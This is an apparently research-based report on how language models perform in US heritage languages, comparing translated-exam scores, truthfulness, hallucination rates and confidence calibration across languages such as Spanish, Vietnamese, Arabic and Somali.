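On translated exams, the strongest models score almost as high in the larger heritage languages as in English. For Claude Fable 5.2, a leading model from Anthropic, the Spanish score is 99.8% of the English score. In the voting audit, however, the rate of complete answers from chatbots was 16 percentage points lower in Spanish than in English. There is also still a gap on exams for smaller models, for languages with little written material, and often when a model has to write an answer instead of picking one from a list.

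All the tests in this section vary the language of the prompt, and none of the researchers recruited heritage speakers as users.

### How a translated exam works

Most of these tests are based on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of about 14,000 English multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. The model picks one of four answers to each question, and a program checks its choice against the answer key. Random guessing would score about 25%.

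A version of the exam in another language has translated questions and answer options but keeps the same answer key. OpenAI hired professional translators for 14 languages and released the result as MMMLU (the extra M stands for "multilingual"). *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) covers 42 languages, including English. The team ran the whole exam through Google Translate, then had people correct as much as possible. Paid professionals worked on Spanish, Arabic, French and Hindi, and community contributors worked on eleven other languages, including Vietnamese. For ten more, including Chinese and Korean, the team used the MMMLU translations. The remaining sixteen languages have only the machine translation.

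Human reviewers edited 36.9% of the translated questions they checked. When nobody has reviewed a translation, a model can lose points because the question is garbled, which makes the language gap look larger than it is.

The exam's content is heavily American. Reviewers of a 2,850-question sample found that 28% of the questions required cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge, and 73.9% of those about Western culture required knowledge of the United States. This is a serious flaw in a test for the whole world, as Singh and colleagues argue. It matters less for Vietnamese speakers in Houston, because questions about American government are more relevant to them than to Vietnamese speakers in Hanoi.

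### The newest scores relative to English

Anthropic's developer page *Multilingual support* gives Global-MMLU results for four current models. Each figure is a percentage of the same model's English score, so 99% for Spanish means that the model gets 99 questions right in Spanish for every 100 it gets right in English.

| Language | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
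| Spanish | 98.1% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 97.7% | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Arabic | 96.6% | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Korean | 97.0% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Hindi | 96.6% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Bengali | 95.4% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| Swahili | 94.0% | 96.9% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 87.0% | 93.6% | 96.3% | 98.5% |

The model matters at least as much as the language. Haiku, the smallest of the four, loses 1.9% in Spanish, which is more than Fable loses in Yoruba. In Yoruba, Haiku loses 13%, nearly nine times as much as Fable. Someone who uses a cheap or free chatbot in a language with few resources faces both disadvantages.

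Relative scores also make a gap look smaller than error counts do. Suppose Haiku gets a hypothetical 90% of questions right in English. It would then get about 88% right in Spanish and 78% in Yoruba. That means 10 errors per hundred questions in English, about 12 in Spanish and about 22 in Yoruba, so a Yoruba speaker would get more than twice as many wrong answers as an English speaker.

The smallest differences in the table are too small to interpret. If Fable's English score is also around 90%, its 0.2% Spanish deficit comes to about 25 questions out of 14,000. Anthropic excluded questions that its safety filters blocked or that a model left unanswered. These made up as much as 1.7% of the questions for any score, or nearly 240. If the filters blocked different questions in different languages, this alone could create or erase a deficit of 25 questions. The exclusions also favor the models,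 because a person whose question is blocked gets no answer.

The models ran at the highest effort setting, which lets them reason the longest before answering. Most people asking a quick question on a phone probably get answers based on less reasoning.

The figures for Google's and OpenAI's models are a year older and less detailed. In Google's November 2025 comparison, as transcribed by Kellogg (2025), Gemini 3 Pro answered 91.8% of the multilingual exam correctly, GPT-5.1 91.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 89.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 89.1%. These scores are averaged over languages, so they can't show a gap with English. They can also hide a bad result in one language, since a model that scored 93% in thirteen languages and 76% in a fourteenth would still average 91.8%.

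The gaps used to be much larger. In its August 2024 system card (a safety report) for GPT-4o, OpenAI published results in five African languages on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. GPT-4o got 94.8% right in English, 86.5% in Swahili, 71.4% in Amharic and 65.8% in Yoruba. The smaller GPT-4o mini got 93.9% in English but only 43.8% in Yoruba. ARC-Easy is easier than MMLU, so these figures aren't exactly comparable with Anthropic's, but GPT-4o's 29-point drop from English to Yoruba is larger than any gap in the 2026 table.

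OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (November 2025) described MMMLU as saturated because the top models all score too high for the test to distinguish them. It also criticized multiple-choice and translation tasks for missing context, culture and "the things that matter to people where they live". OpenAI was introducing its own test, but the scores support the complaint.

### How "no comment" can look like honesty

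An exam of this kind tests knowledge, whereas the 817 questions in TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) test whether a model repeats common misconceptions, such as that a chameleon changes color to match any background. For *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues had professionals translate the questions into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. The translations keep the American references, so models get the same questions in each language.

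The team tested twelve open models, which anyone can download, from Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 families and Google's Gemma 2 family. Six were base models, which have only learned to continue a text. The other six were instruction-tuned, or trained further to respond to requests, as chatbots are.

The main results come from a judge model, a language model that Calvo Figueras and colleagues trained to rate written answers as truthful or not. They also calculated a multiple-choice score called MC2. The last row of the table is calculated from the two rows above it, assuming that every uninformative answer counted as truthful.

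| Average of six models | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned: written answers truthful | 76.5% | 72.2% | 69.1% | 67.1% | 55.1% |
| Instruction-tuned: MC2 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 57.1 | 58.2 | 51.7 |
| Base: written answers truthful | 46.3% | 51.7% | 50.0% | 54.1% | 42.1% |
| Base: written answers informative | 94.0% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 93.5% |
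| Base: both truthful and informative | 40.3% | 33.0% | 35.1% | 35.7% | 35.6% |

On TruthfulQA, base models scored about five points higher for truthfulness in Spanish than in English because they declined to answer more often. The benchmark counts "I have no comment" as truthful, since it asserts nothing false. Each test began with six sample questions and answers to show the format, and one sample gave "I have no comment" as the answer to a question asking for the square root of a banana. The base models apparently copied this reply much more often in Spanish, Catalan and Galician than in English.

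Llama 3 70B's base version is the clearest case. Human raters found 58 of its 100 Spanish answers truthful, compared with 36 in English, but only 67 of the Spanish answers were informative, compared with 98 in English. If the raters counted all the uninformative answers as truthful, then 25 Spanish answers and 34 English ones were both truthful and informative, which turns a 22-point lead for Spanish into a nine-point deficit. Under the same assumption, the average five-point lead for Spanish becomes a seven-point deficit.

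In Basque, by contrast, base models were about as informative as in English, and their lower truthfulness came from repeating misconceptions. All of them wrote, for example, that a worm cut in half becomes two worms.

Instruction-tuned models rarely gave empty answers, so their scores are easier to trust. These models scored about four points lower in Spanish than in English, and 21 points lower in Basque. Human raters checked 100 questions for three of them and judged an average of 69% of the English answers truthful, compared with 68% of the Spanish and 48% of the Basque. The Spanish gap is too small for a sample of 100 to confirm, but the Basque gap is clear.

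The average also hides Llama 3.1 70B's drop from 79.1% in English to 66.2% in Spanish. The much smaller Llama 3 8B scored 66% in both languages. Within a family, larger models were usually more truthful, but they did not always have a smaller language gap.

### Why the two scoring methods disagree

According to MC2, instruction-tuned models are equally truthful in English and Spanish, and slightly more so in Galician. The judge model puts Galician more than nine points behind English. The methods measure different things. MC2 takes a list of true and false reference answers and works out how much of the model's probability goes to the true ones:

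$$\text{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{\text{true}} P(\text{answer})}{\sum_{\text{true}} P(\text{answer}) + \sum_{\text{false}} P(\text{answer})}$$

MC2 measures the share of probability a model puts on the true answers in a fixed list, without having the model write an answer. It may therefore miss errors that would appear in a written answer, such as misreading the Galician question, contradicting itself or stating a falsehood that isn't on the list. A small shift in probability can also have a large effect on what a model writes. If the share on the true answers falls from 55% to 45%, MC2 drops by only ten points, but a model that writes its most probable answer may switch from the truth to the misconception.

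The judge's ratings matched human ratings more closely than MC2 did in every language. Their agreement with human ratings, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.74 in English, 0.70 in Spanish and 0.60 in Basque. The judge's ratings are therefore the better guide for people who read written answers, although they are least reliable in Basque, where the gap is largest. The human ratings of the Basque answers make it unlikely that errors by the judge created that gap.

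Calvo Figueras and colleagues examined the answers of Gemma 2 27B, the best model overall, and found that the English ones were longer and better at explaining why a belief is false. Even a good judge misses this shortfall in Spanish if it only rates answers as truthful or untruthful. The shortfall resembles the missing detail in the voting audit.

### Open questions in Indian languages

Tests that require written answers are especially common for Indian languages, several of which are also heritage languages in the United States. For *Better To Ask in English*, Rohera, Ginimav and colleagues (2025) asked 200 questions about Indian history, geography, politics, literature and economics in English and 19 Indian languages. A large Llama model compared each answer with a reference answer and rated its factual accuracy from 1 to 5.

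| Model | English | Hindi | Telugu | Gujarati | Punjabi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.24 | 4.32 | – | – | – | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.69 | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.42 | 3.08 | 2.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.35 | 3.28 | 2.86 | 2.83 | 2.71 | 1.95 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.11 | 2.72 | 1.93 | 1.94 | 1.66 | 1.59 |

Models mostly showed more knowledge of Maharashtra in English than in Marathi, even though Marathi speakers are the people most likely to ask about it. Asked when the Bahmani Sultanate began, GPT-4o gave the correct year, 1347, in English but 1431 in Marathi. Asked who edited the first Marathi newspaper, it named the right person in English but the wrong one in Marathi. In both cases, the model had the fact but failed to produce it in Marathi.

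In Rohera and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate in Hindi than in English, which contradicts their conclusion that models do better in English than in every other language on every measure. The gap in their table is mainly in small models and grows as the models get smaller, much as it does between Fable and Haiku.

The Urdu result is probably a mistake. Urdu and Odia have identical scores, to two decimal places, for all three models on all six measures. Two languages are unlikely to match on all 18 scores by chance, so one column is probably a copy of the other. The Urdu scores are therefore not reliable evidence for Urdu speakers in the US. Also, no human checked the judge model's ratings, and that model may be worse at reading Bengali than English.

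Scores were much lower on a harder test, *BHRAM-IL* (Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues, 2025), which measures hallucination, the production of fluent but false output. It has 10,265 questions in English, Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi and Odia, most of them parallel across the five languages. They range from simple facts to mathematics and putting jumbled words in order. The best of the 14 open models tested, GPT-OSS 120B, scored 0.44 out of 1.

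That score doesn't mean that 56% of its answers were false, because most of the tasks required an exact match with the reference, and an answer in the wrong language usually failed. Although GPT-OSS 120B was told to reply in the language of the question, it used a different one 29% of the time. When the researchers compared those answers with the reference in the language the model had used, and allowed small differences in spelling, its score rose to 0.61.

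Whether an answer in the wrong language is a failure depends on the user. A correct English answer to a question asked in Gujarati serves a bilingual user almost as well as one in Gujarati, but a user who reads only Gujarati can't read it.

Terdalkar and colleagues also asked questions with a false assumption built in, such as who the prime minister of Gujarat is. Gujarat is a state and has a chief minister. The models scored 0.57 on these questions in English but about 0.38 in the Indian languages. The voting audit found nearly equal refutation rates in English and Spanish, but it tested commercial models and often used well-known rumors. A false assumption that nobody has written about is probably a harder test.

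OpenAI introduced IndQA in 2025 to test models on questions closer to what people ask. 261 Indian experts wrote its 2,278 questions directly in 12 languages, and a grader checks each answer against a list of points it should include or avoid, which could catch omissions. But the questions differ between languages, and OpenAI selected ones that its own models had mostly failed, so it warns against using the scores to compare languages. IndQA can be used to track whether a model's Punjabi answers improve, but not to measure the gap between Punjabi and English.

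### Giving the model the facts

A model can also hallucinate when the correct answer is in the text it is given. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) tested five open models on questions about Wikipedia passages in English, German, Danish and Icelandic. Its test, MultiWikiQHalluA, measures faithfulness, or whether the passage supports the answer, rather than the model's factual knowledge.

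A detector program marked each part of an answer that the passage didn't support. The figures below are the shares of answers with at least one marked part.

| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito 32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito 70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

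Going from the smallest model to a medium-sized one removed most of the Danish errors, but the largest model still had unsupported content in 19% of its Icelandic answers, about six times the English rate. A common remedy for poor sources is to give the model a reliable document, such as a county's voting leaflet. If these results carry over, the model could still give inaccurate answers about a leaflet in a smaller language.

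The size of the gap is uncertain, however. Thoresen and Smart trained the detector on false answers that GPT-5-mini made up, and they warn that it may raise more false alarms in languages like Icelandic. The passages and questions apparently also differ between languages, so some may be harder. The strongest commercial models would very likely do better than these five, but how much better they would do in Icelandic is unknown.

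### Which heritage languages have a test

Spanish has professional translations of both MMLU and TruthfulQA, so researchers can test models better in Spanish than in any other heritage language in the United States. Test coverage for eight others is much more uneven.

| Language | Translated MMLU | Who checked the translation | Anthropic's scores, Fable 5.2 to Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | MMMLU and Global-MMLU | Professionals | 99.6% to 97.0% |
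| Arabic | MMMLU and Global-MMLU | Professionals | 99.6% to 96.6% |
| Vietnamese | Global-MMLU | Community contributors, in part | Not listed |
| Tagalog (as Filipino) | Global-MMLU | Nobody | Not listed |
| Somali | Global-MMLU | Nobody | Not listed |
| Haitian Creole | Neither | – | – |
| Hmong | Neither | – | – |
| Navajo | Neither | – | – |

Korean and Arabic have usable tests of exam knowledge. Vietnamese scores need more careful interpretation because the language is in Global-MMLU's community group. Languages could enter that group with as few as 50 human-translated questions, and contributors edited only 362 questions per language on average. Researchers would have to check the Tagalog and Somali translations before trusting a low score in either language.

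Anthropic's page lists exactly the 14 languages with professional translation or editing. This makes sense for quality, but it leaves out Vietnamese and Tagalog, each spoken at home by well over a million people in the United States. It could also easily make multilingual performance look better than it is, because Somali and the other machine-translated languages never appear.

A model's score in another African language, such as Yoruba, is a poor substitute for its score in Somali. Singh and colleagues tested 14 models in 2024 and found that accuracy varied about twice as much across low-resource languages (those with little digital text to train on, including Somali) as across high-resource ones.

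The open-ended tests described above have no published results for any of the eight languages. MultiWikiQHalluA comes closest. Thoresen and Smart have released made-up false answers in 215 languages, but they have trained detectors for only 30 European ones, so it is not yet a working test for Korean or Tagalog. Three of the open-ended tests include Hindi, whose speakers are the least likely of the large groups to have limited English proficiency, but none include Vietnamese, whose speakers are the most likely.

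Machine-translating TruthfulQA would be a cheap way to fill part of this gap in the evidence. Calvo Figueras and colleagues repeated their experiment with questions translated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the averages barely changed. Instruction-tuned models scored 71.3% in Spanish instead of 72.2%, and 56.1% in Basque instead of 55.1%. About 100 individual ratings changed per experiment, in both directions, so machine translation seems good enough for comparing averages but not for comparing two answers to one question. The method also needs a model that translates the language well, which is a reasonable assumption for Vietnamese or Tagalog but doubtful for Navajo or Hmong.

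Building tests from Wikipedia is harder in small languages. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) matched facts from a database with passages in 316 Wikipedia editions. When an article on the subject existed, the program found supporting evidence 79% of the time in high-resource languages and 36% in low-resource ones. The main obstacle was finding the fact within the article, so better matching could raise the lower figure.

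Even for well-covered languages, tests usually use one language written in its native script. IndQA is unusual in including Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. Anthropic advises developers to submit text in its native script and avoid transliteration, so the 99.6% for Arabic may not apply to a US-raised speaker who types Arabic in Latin letters.

### Why exam scores and voting answers diverge

Consider the fictional Vietnamese-speaking voter who has missed the registration deadline. An exam writer could ask whether she can still register and offer four options: no; yes, online; yes, by mail; or yes, in person with proof of address. A model that picks the last one gets full marks. Yet the option itself supplied the proof of address, the very detail that a written answer might leave out. Missing or hedged detail accounted for ten of the 16 points in the voting audit, and a multiple-choice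 exam can't detect that kind of loss. It also gives the same mark to a lucky guess as to solid knowledge. (What the model's confidence adds is a matter for "Does expressed confidence show readers when the model is wrong?")

Recognizing a fact is easier than recalling it, and models with similar scores on a multiple-choice exam can differ greatly in recall. Google's 2025 comparison, as Kellogg transcribed it, also covers SimpleQA Verified, an English test of short factual questions without answer options. The four models that scored within three points of each other on the multilingual exam ranged from 29.3% to 72.1% on this test. The multilingual exam could also miss a sizable difference in recall between languages.

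The exam is full of American topics, so avoiding them can't be what makes it easy in Spanish. Even if Sonnet 5.5's whole 1% loss in Spanish fell on the 28% of questions that need cultural or regional knowledge, the loss on those would be only about 3.6%. American subject matter can't explain a 16-point gap by itself. As in the comparison with health questions, a likelier reason is how widely the facts are documented. Textbooks in many languages cover the separation of powers, but few sources in any language explain what a particular county does with an unsigned ballot envelope.

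Few of the exam's questions depend on recent change. Singh and colleagues' reviewers found that time affected the answer to only 2.4% of the sampled questions, whereas the voting audit deliberately chose states with new laws and lawsuits. Results on TruthfulQA suggest that models find questions easier when the answers don't depend on time or context. Aula-Blasco and colleagues had classed 288 of its questions as universal and the other 529 as dependent on time or context, such as what American law forbids people to do to a flag. When Calvo Figueras and colleagues scored the two groups separately, every instruction-tuned model did substantially better on the universal questions, and some scored close to 90%. The researchers expect modern models to quickly approach the maximum score on a test made only of universal questions, which is more or less what has happened with MMMLU.

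Part of the contrast may come from differences in the models and settings tested. The audit used the models that free users got in June 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Anthropic's exam scores are for newer models at maximum effort. GPT-5.5 lost only seven points in Spanish in the audit, so stronger models may well narrow the voting gap too. Showing this would require testing the same model at the same setting on both kinds of question.

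## Does expressed confidence show readers when the model is wrong?

Expressed confidence helps readers spot wrong answers only to a limited extent, and usually less so outside English. Researchers have studied both the wording users see and a model's internal confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer. In most tests, answers with higher confidence are right more often, but the difference tends to shrink when the question is not in English.

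Most of the findings below come from changing the language of the prompt. People were also asked to judge or act on a model's wording in two studies, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) and *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026). Neither study recruited heritage speakers as a group or included Spanish.

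### Internal confidence in small open models

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured internal confidence, the probability a model gave to the option it chose, in eight families of small open models. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They answered multiple-choice questions from MMMLU, the professionally translated exam, with 1,000 questions in each of 15 languages. They also answered multiple-choice questions about short passages from Belebele, with 400 questions in each of 122 language variants.

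Llama 3.1 8B, which the paper calls LLaMA3, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.6% on the English exam. Its ECE was 18.2% in Spanish and averaged 23.1% over the 14 languages other than English.

| Llama 3.1 8B on MMMLU | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 58.8% | 68.0% | 44.2% | 4.6% |
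| Spanish | 52.0% | 46.1% | 52.6% | 39.0% | 18.2% |
| Korean | 42.5% | 31.2% | 33.5% | 29.5% | 30.9% |
| Hindi | 39.9% | 31.7% | 34.1% | 30.1% | 28.3% |
| Arabic | 38.2% | 29.5% | 31.7% | 28.0% | 33.1% |
| Yoruba | 27.4% | 29.4% | 31.5% | 28.7% | 8.2% |

In most languages the model was underconfident. In Spanish, for example, it got 52% of the questions right with a mean confidence of 46%. Its confidence was also less useful for spotting errors in Spanish and Arabic than in English. Mean confidence was 24 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones in English, 14 points higher in Spanish and 4 points higher in Arabic.

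Aya, a model designed to cover many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. Its mean confidence on the exam was 77%, but its accuracy was below 50%. Its ECE was 20.7% in English and 28.2% in Spanish. Zhou and colleagues say Aya differs from Llama because Llama's developers focused the last stages of training on English, while Aya's paid less attention to calibration. This is plausible, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it. A comparison within the Qwen family is a little more informative. Qwen2.5, trained on text in 29 languages, had an ECE 5.5 points higher in other languages than in English. For Qwen3, trained on 119 languages, the gap was 1.6 points, but it also had twice as much training text.

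The exact ECE figures need some caution. Under the standard formula, which weights each bin by its size, the square of the ECE cannot exceed the Brier score. The paper gives an ECE of 39.8% and a Brier score of 6.2% for the Mistral model in Hindi, but 39.8% squared is 15.8%. Several other entries break the same limit. The team's program may have weighted all bins equally, so that a few answers in a nearly empty bin could add a lot to the ECE. This would also explain an odd result in Chinese, where Llama's mean confidence (23.2%) almost equaled its accuracy (23.1%) but its ECE was 42%.

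The fivefold difference between English and other languages may therefore be exaggerated. The finding that English does better is more reliable, because measures that don't use bins also show it. Llama's Brier score was worse in Spanish (0.219) than in English (0.176). Its AUROC, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.72 in Spanish and 0.80 in English. Average AUROC was lower outside English in all eight families.

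### A low calibration error can hide useless answers

In Llama's exam results, Yoruba's ECE of 8.2% was the lowest of any language except English. The model answered only 27% of the Yoruba questions correctly, little better than blind guessing, but its mean confidence was also low, at 29%. That good calibration doesn't help a Yoruba speaker who needs an answer, and a speaker who sees a fluent answer without the confidence score could be misled.

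The same thing happens in languages that matter more in the United States. Belebele covers Tagalog, Somali and Haitian Creole. Its published figures for expected calibration error (ECE) are probably more reliable than the exam's, because they stay within the limit set by the Brier score.

| Llama 3.1 8B on Belebele | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| English | 87.8% | 4.0% |
| Spanish | 84.0% | 5.8% |
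| Vietnamese | 83.5% | 8.7% |
| Arabic | 79.5% | 11.8% |
| Korean | 77.8% | 14.5% |
| Tagalog | 75.2% | 7.8% |
| Haitian Creole | 55.8% | 4.6% |
| Somali | 35.2% | 3.9% |
| Arabic, probably in Latin letters | 29.8% | 3.6% |

By expected calibration error (ECE) alone, the model looks as good in Somali as in English, though it got 35% of the Somali questions right and 88% of the English ones. It looks worse in Vietnamese than in Haitian Creole, though it is far more accurate in Vietnamese. Anyone who publishes an ECE for these languages should report the accuracy with it.

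The last row is especially relevant to US-raised speakers who type Arabic in Latin letters. The paper's table lists Arabic twice without naming the script, and the second entry is almost certainly Belebele's Latin-letter version. Accuracy on that version was close to chance, compared with almost 80% in Arabic script. The test is harder than ordinary use because both the passage and the question are in Latin letters, and larger models may do much better. But scores in Arabic script clearly can't substitute for scores in Latin letters.

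### Better confidence before the last layer

A language model processes text in a series of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Normally the model converts only the last layer's output into probabilities for the next word. Zhou and colleagues applied the same conversion to every earlier layer and recorded how much probability each layer gave to the model's final answer.

In English, confidence matched accuracy more closely with each layer, through the last. In most other languages, the match was closest in the late-intermediate layers, from about layer 24 on, and then worsened toward the last layer. Taking confidence from layer 29 instead of layer 32 cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by more than 13 points in German and 16 in Hindi. The same pattern appeared in all eight families and in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers.

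The proposed explanation is that the intermediate layers represent meaning in much the same way in every language, and the last layers turn that meaning into words. Because the training data is heavily English, the confidence of those last layers would be calibrated mainly for English. The results are consistent with this, but testing it directly would require changing the training and checking whether the pattern disappears.

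The team used the finding to build a correction called LACE, short for Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble. It works as follows:

1. Collect questions with known answers in the language. The team used 1,000 per language, and 500 led to nearly the same choice of layers.
2. Calculate the ECE of every layer on those questions, and keep the layers that do better than the last one.
3. For a new question, let the model answer as usual, but take the average of the kept layers' probabilities as its confidence.
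4. Adjust that average with a correction for the language, fitted on the same known answers.

On the multilingual exam, the first three steps lowered Llama's ECE from 22.4% to 6.0%, and the fourth lowered it to 3.1%. Aya's ECE fell from 24.4% to 11.4% after three steps and to 3.5% after the fourth. If the ECE calculation is flawed, these improvements may be overstated too. But the first three steps also improved Llama's Brier score from 0.230 to 0.205 and its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73.

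LACE changes a model's confidence but not its answers, so a Somali speaker would get the same wrong answers as before. The method helps only if the developer shows the confidence or acts on it, for instance by adding a warning. It also needs access to the model's layers, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial chatbots. Wrong language labels are a minor problem, since Llama's ECE rose only from 6.0% to 6.3% when the team deliberately mislabeled a fifth of the questions. But LACE picks one set of layers per language, and Zhou and colleagues leave text that mixes languages to future work. Improving calibration in other languages may also worsen it in English. On written math problems, the method cut Llama's average ECE outside English from 38.4% to 19.3% but raised it in English from 14.8% to 18.1%.

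Communities with few labeled questions in their own language might be able to use a confidence estimator trained in another. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a small program, called a probe, to predict from a model's layers whether its answer is correct. They trained it only on French questions and tested it on five other languages. With Qwen3 8B, on short factual questions, it ranked Spanish answers almost as well as a probe trained on Spanish, with an AUROC of 0.82. Its confidence values transferred less well, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.20 in Spanish and 0.12 in French. The probe relied mostly on the middle layers, which fits a representation shared across languages. But French and Spanish are closely related, and the probe ranked answers less well in more distant languages, so this is only weak evidence that the method would work for Vietnamese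 or Somali.

### Are models more overconfident outside English?

Llama's exam results contradict the common claim that models are more overconfident outside English, but results from newer models support it. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 leading open decision models in November 2026. Developers fine-tune such models to give a probability for each of several options, so that other software can act on these probabilities, for example by blocking a request that is probably harmful. Most of the 25 build on recent models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families.

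In English, the decision models' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only 0.4 points on average. In other languages both fell, but confidence fell about half as much. Llama's confidence, however, fell more than its accuracy.

| Change from English, in points | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B: confidence | Decision models: accuracy | Decision models: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | −9.2 | −12.7 | −1.8 | −0.9 |
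| Vietnamese | – | – | −2.6 | −1.4 |
| Arabic | −23.0 | −29.3 | −4.1 | −1.8 |
| Hindi | −21.3 | −27.1 | −4.8 | −2.9 |

A model becomes more overconfident in another language if its confidence falls by less than its accuracy. The decision models became more overconfident in 301 of 325 combinations of model and language. In Spanish this happened with 23 of the 25 models, but the average increase was just 0.9 points.

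Calibration depends on the task as well as the model. Zhou and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 8B write out solutions to math problems, and measured its confidence by the probability it gave to the words it wrote. In Bengali, 14% of the solutions were right and the ECE was 73%. Underconfidence could explain at most 14 points of that, because confidence can't be lower than zero. The model was therefore almost certainly very overconfident on this task, although it was underconfident when choosing among options. In Spanish it got 56% right with an ECE of 28%, compared with 66% and 19% in English.

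The decision models, Aya and probably Llama in written math are therefore more overconfident outside English, but Llama is not more overconfident in its exam answers. A more widely supported claim is that confidence is a poorer guide to which answers are right outside English. *Beyond the Final Layer* reports Spanish results for six of its model families, and AUROC was lower in Spanish than in English for all six, by 1 to 10 points. Among the decision models, AUROC fell from 0.889 in English to an average of 0.867 in other languages.

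For each model, Du and colleagues found the confidence level above which 95% of its English answers were right, then accepted answers above that level in every language. Of the accepted answers, 5% were wrong in English, 6.6% in Spanish, 6.7% in Vietnamese, 7.6% in Arabic and 10% in Tamil. A company that tests its safeguards only in English would miss these additional errors.

The true differences may be larger, because about a fifth of the items outside English were translations the team had made with a language model. Models scored higher on such translations than on human translations of the same text. On a test of logical inference, the Vietnamese accuracy deficit was 14.4 points with the human translation but only 5.0 with the machine translation. However, as noted earlier, machine translation barely changed average TruthfulQA scores, so whether it makes a test easier probably depends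 on the questions.

How researchers ask about confidence also affects the result. A common method is to ask the model whether its own answer is correct and use the probability it gives to "True" as its confidence. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) kept each answer fixed and translated only that follow-up instruction, which shifted ECE by up to 4 points in their ten small open models. They tested only English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, but the size of the shift suggests that a gap of a point or two in any language could come from the instruction.

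Giving the instruction in English can also hide a calibration gap between languages. When Zhou and colleagues asked Llama in English whether its math solutions were correct, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 11% for English problems and 13% for Spanish ones. When they instead measured confidence by the probability Llama assigned to the words in its solutions, ECE was 19% for English and 28% for Spanish.

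### Confidence that users never see

A model's internal confidence can affect people who never see it. To save money, a company may let a small model answer easy questions and pass the ones it is least confident about to a larger model. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) simulated such a system in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, using questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. When they ranked questions from all four languages by confidence in one list, the share that reached the larger model differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points.

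When a small model passes the questions it is least confident about to a larger one, it passes on fewer in languages where it is wrongly confident. Setting the same quota for each language removed this difference with little loss of overall accuracy. Choosing by confidence was barely better than choosing at random for knowledge questions, though it worked better for reading comprehension and sorting texts by topic. The models in this simulation had at most 4 billion parameters, and commercial systems may choose which questions to pass on in other ways.

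### How often confident-sounding answers are wrong

Users can't see a model's probabilities, so its wording matters more to them. Models rarely express doubt unless a prompt asks for it, so Rathi and colleagues designed prompts that did. They first had crowdworkers in each language write expressions of certainty and uncertainty. They then used these expressions in prompts with ten sample questions, five with a confident comment such as "It's definitely D" and five with a doubtful one such as "It might be B". The model then answered a new question in the same format.

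The team used 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, with three versions of the prompt. Human raters classified GPT-4o's expressions of confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and programs trained on their ratings did the same for two Llama models. All three models date from 2024, so the error rates are out of date, but how people interpret the wording has probably changed less.

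| GPT-4o | English | French | German | Japanese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, all answers | 19% | 24% | 22% | 23% | 24% |
| Wrong, strongly worded answers | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Answers that contained an expression of confidence | 29% | 89% | 55% | 77% | 23% |

In every language, GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong less often than its answers overall. But readers commonly take "definitely" to mean near certainty, and about one in nine strongly worded answers was wrong in English and more than one in six in Mandarin. Most of this difference reflects GPT-4o's lower accuracy in Mandarin, where its overall error rate was also five percentage points higher.

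Strong wording was also more common in Mandarin. Among answers with any expression of confidence, 80% were strongly worded in Mandarin and 42% in English. Multiplying these shares by the error rates gives about 14 wrong but strongly worded answers per hundred in Mandarin, about three times the 5 in English. In Japanese, 59% of the expressions were weak. These patterns broadly match what linguists have found about how people write in the three languages, so the models seem to reproduce the habits of each language without matching their wording to the accuracy of their answers.

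The comparison between English and Mandarin is less reliable than one would expect from the number of answers. GPT-4o left out the requested expression in more than 70% of its answers in both languages, and the expressions it did include may not be typical. The researchers also collected the Mandarin answers in February 2025, five months after the others, and OpenAI may have updated the model in the meantime.

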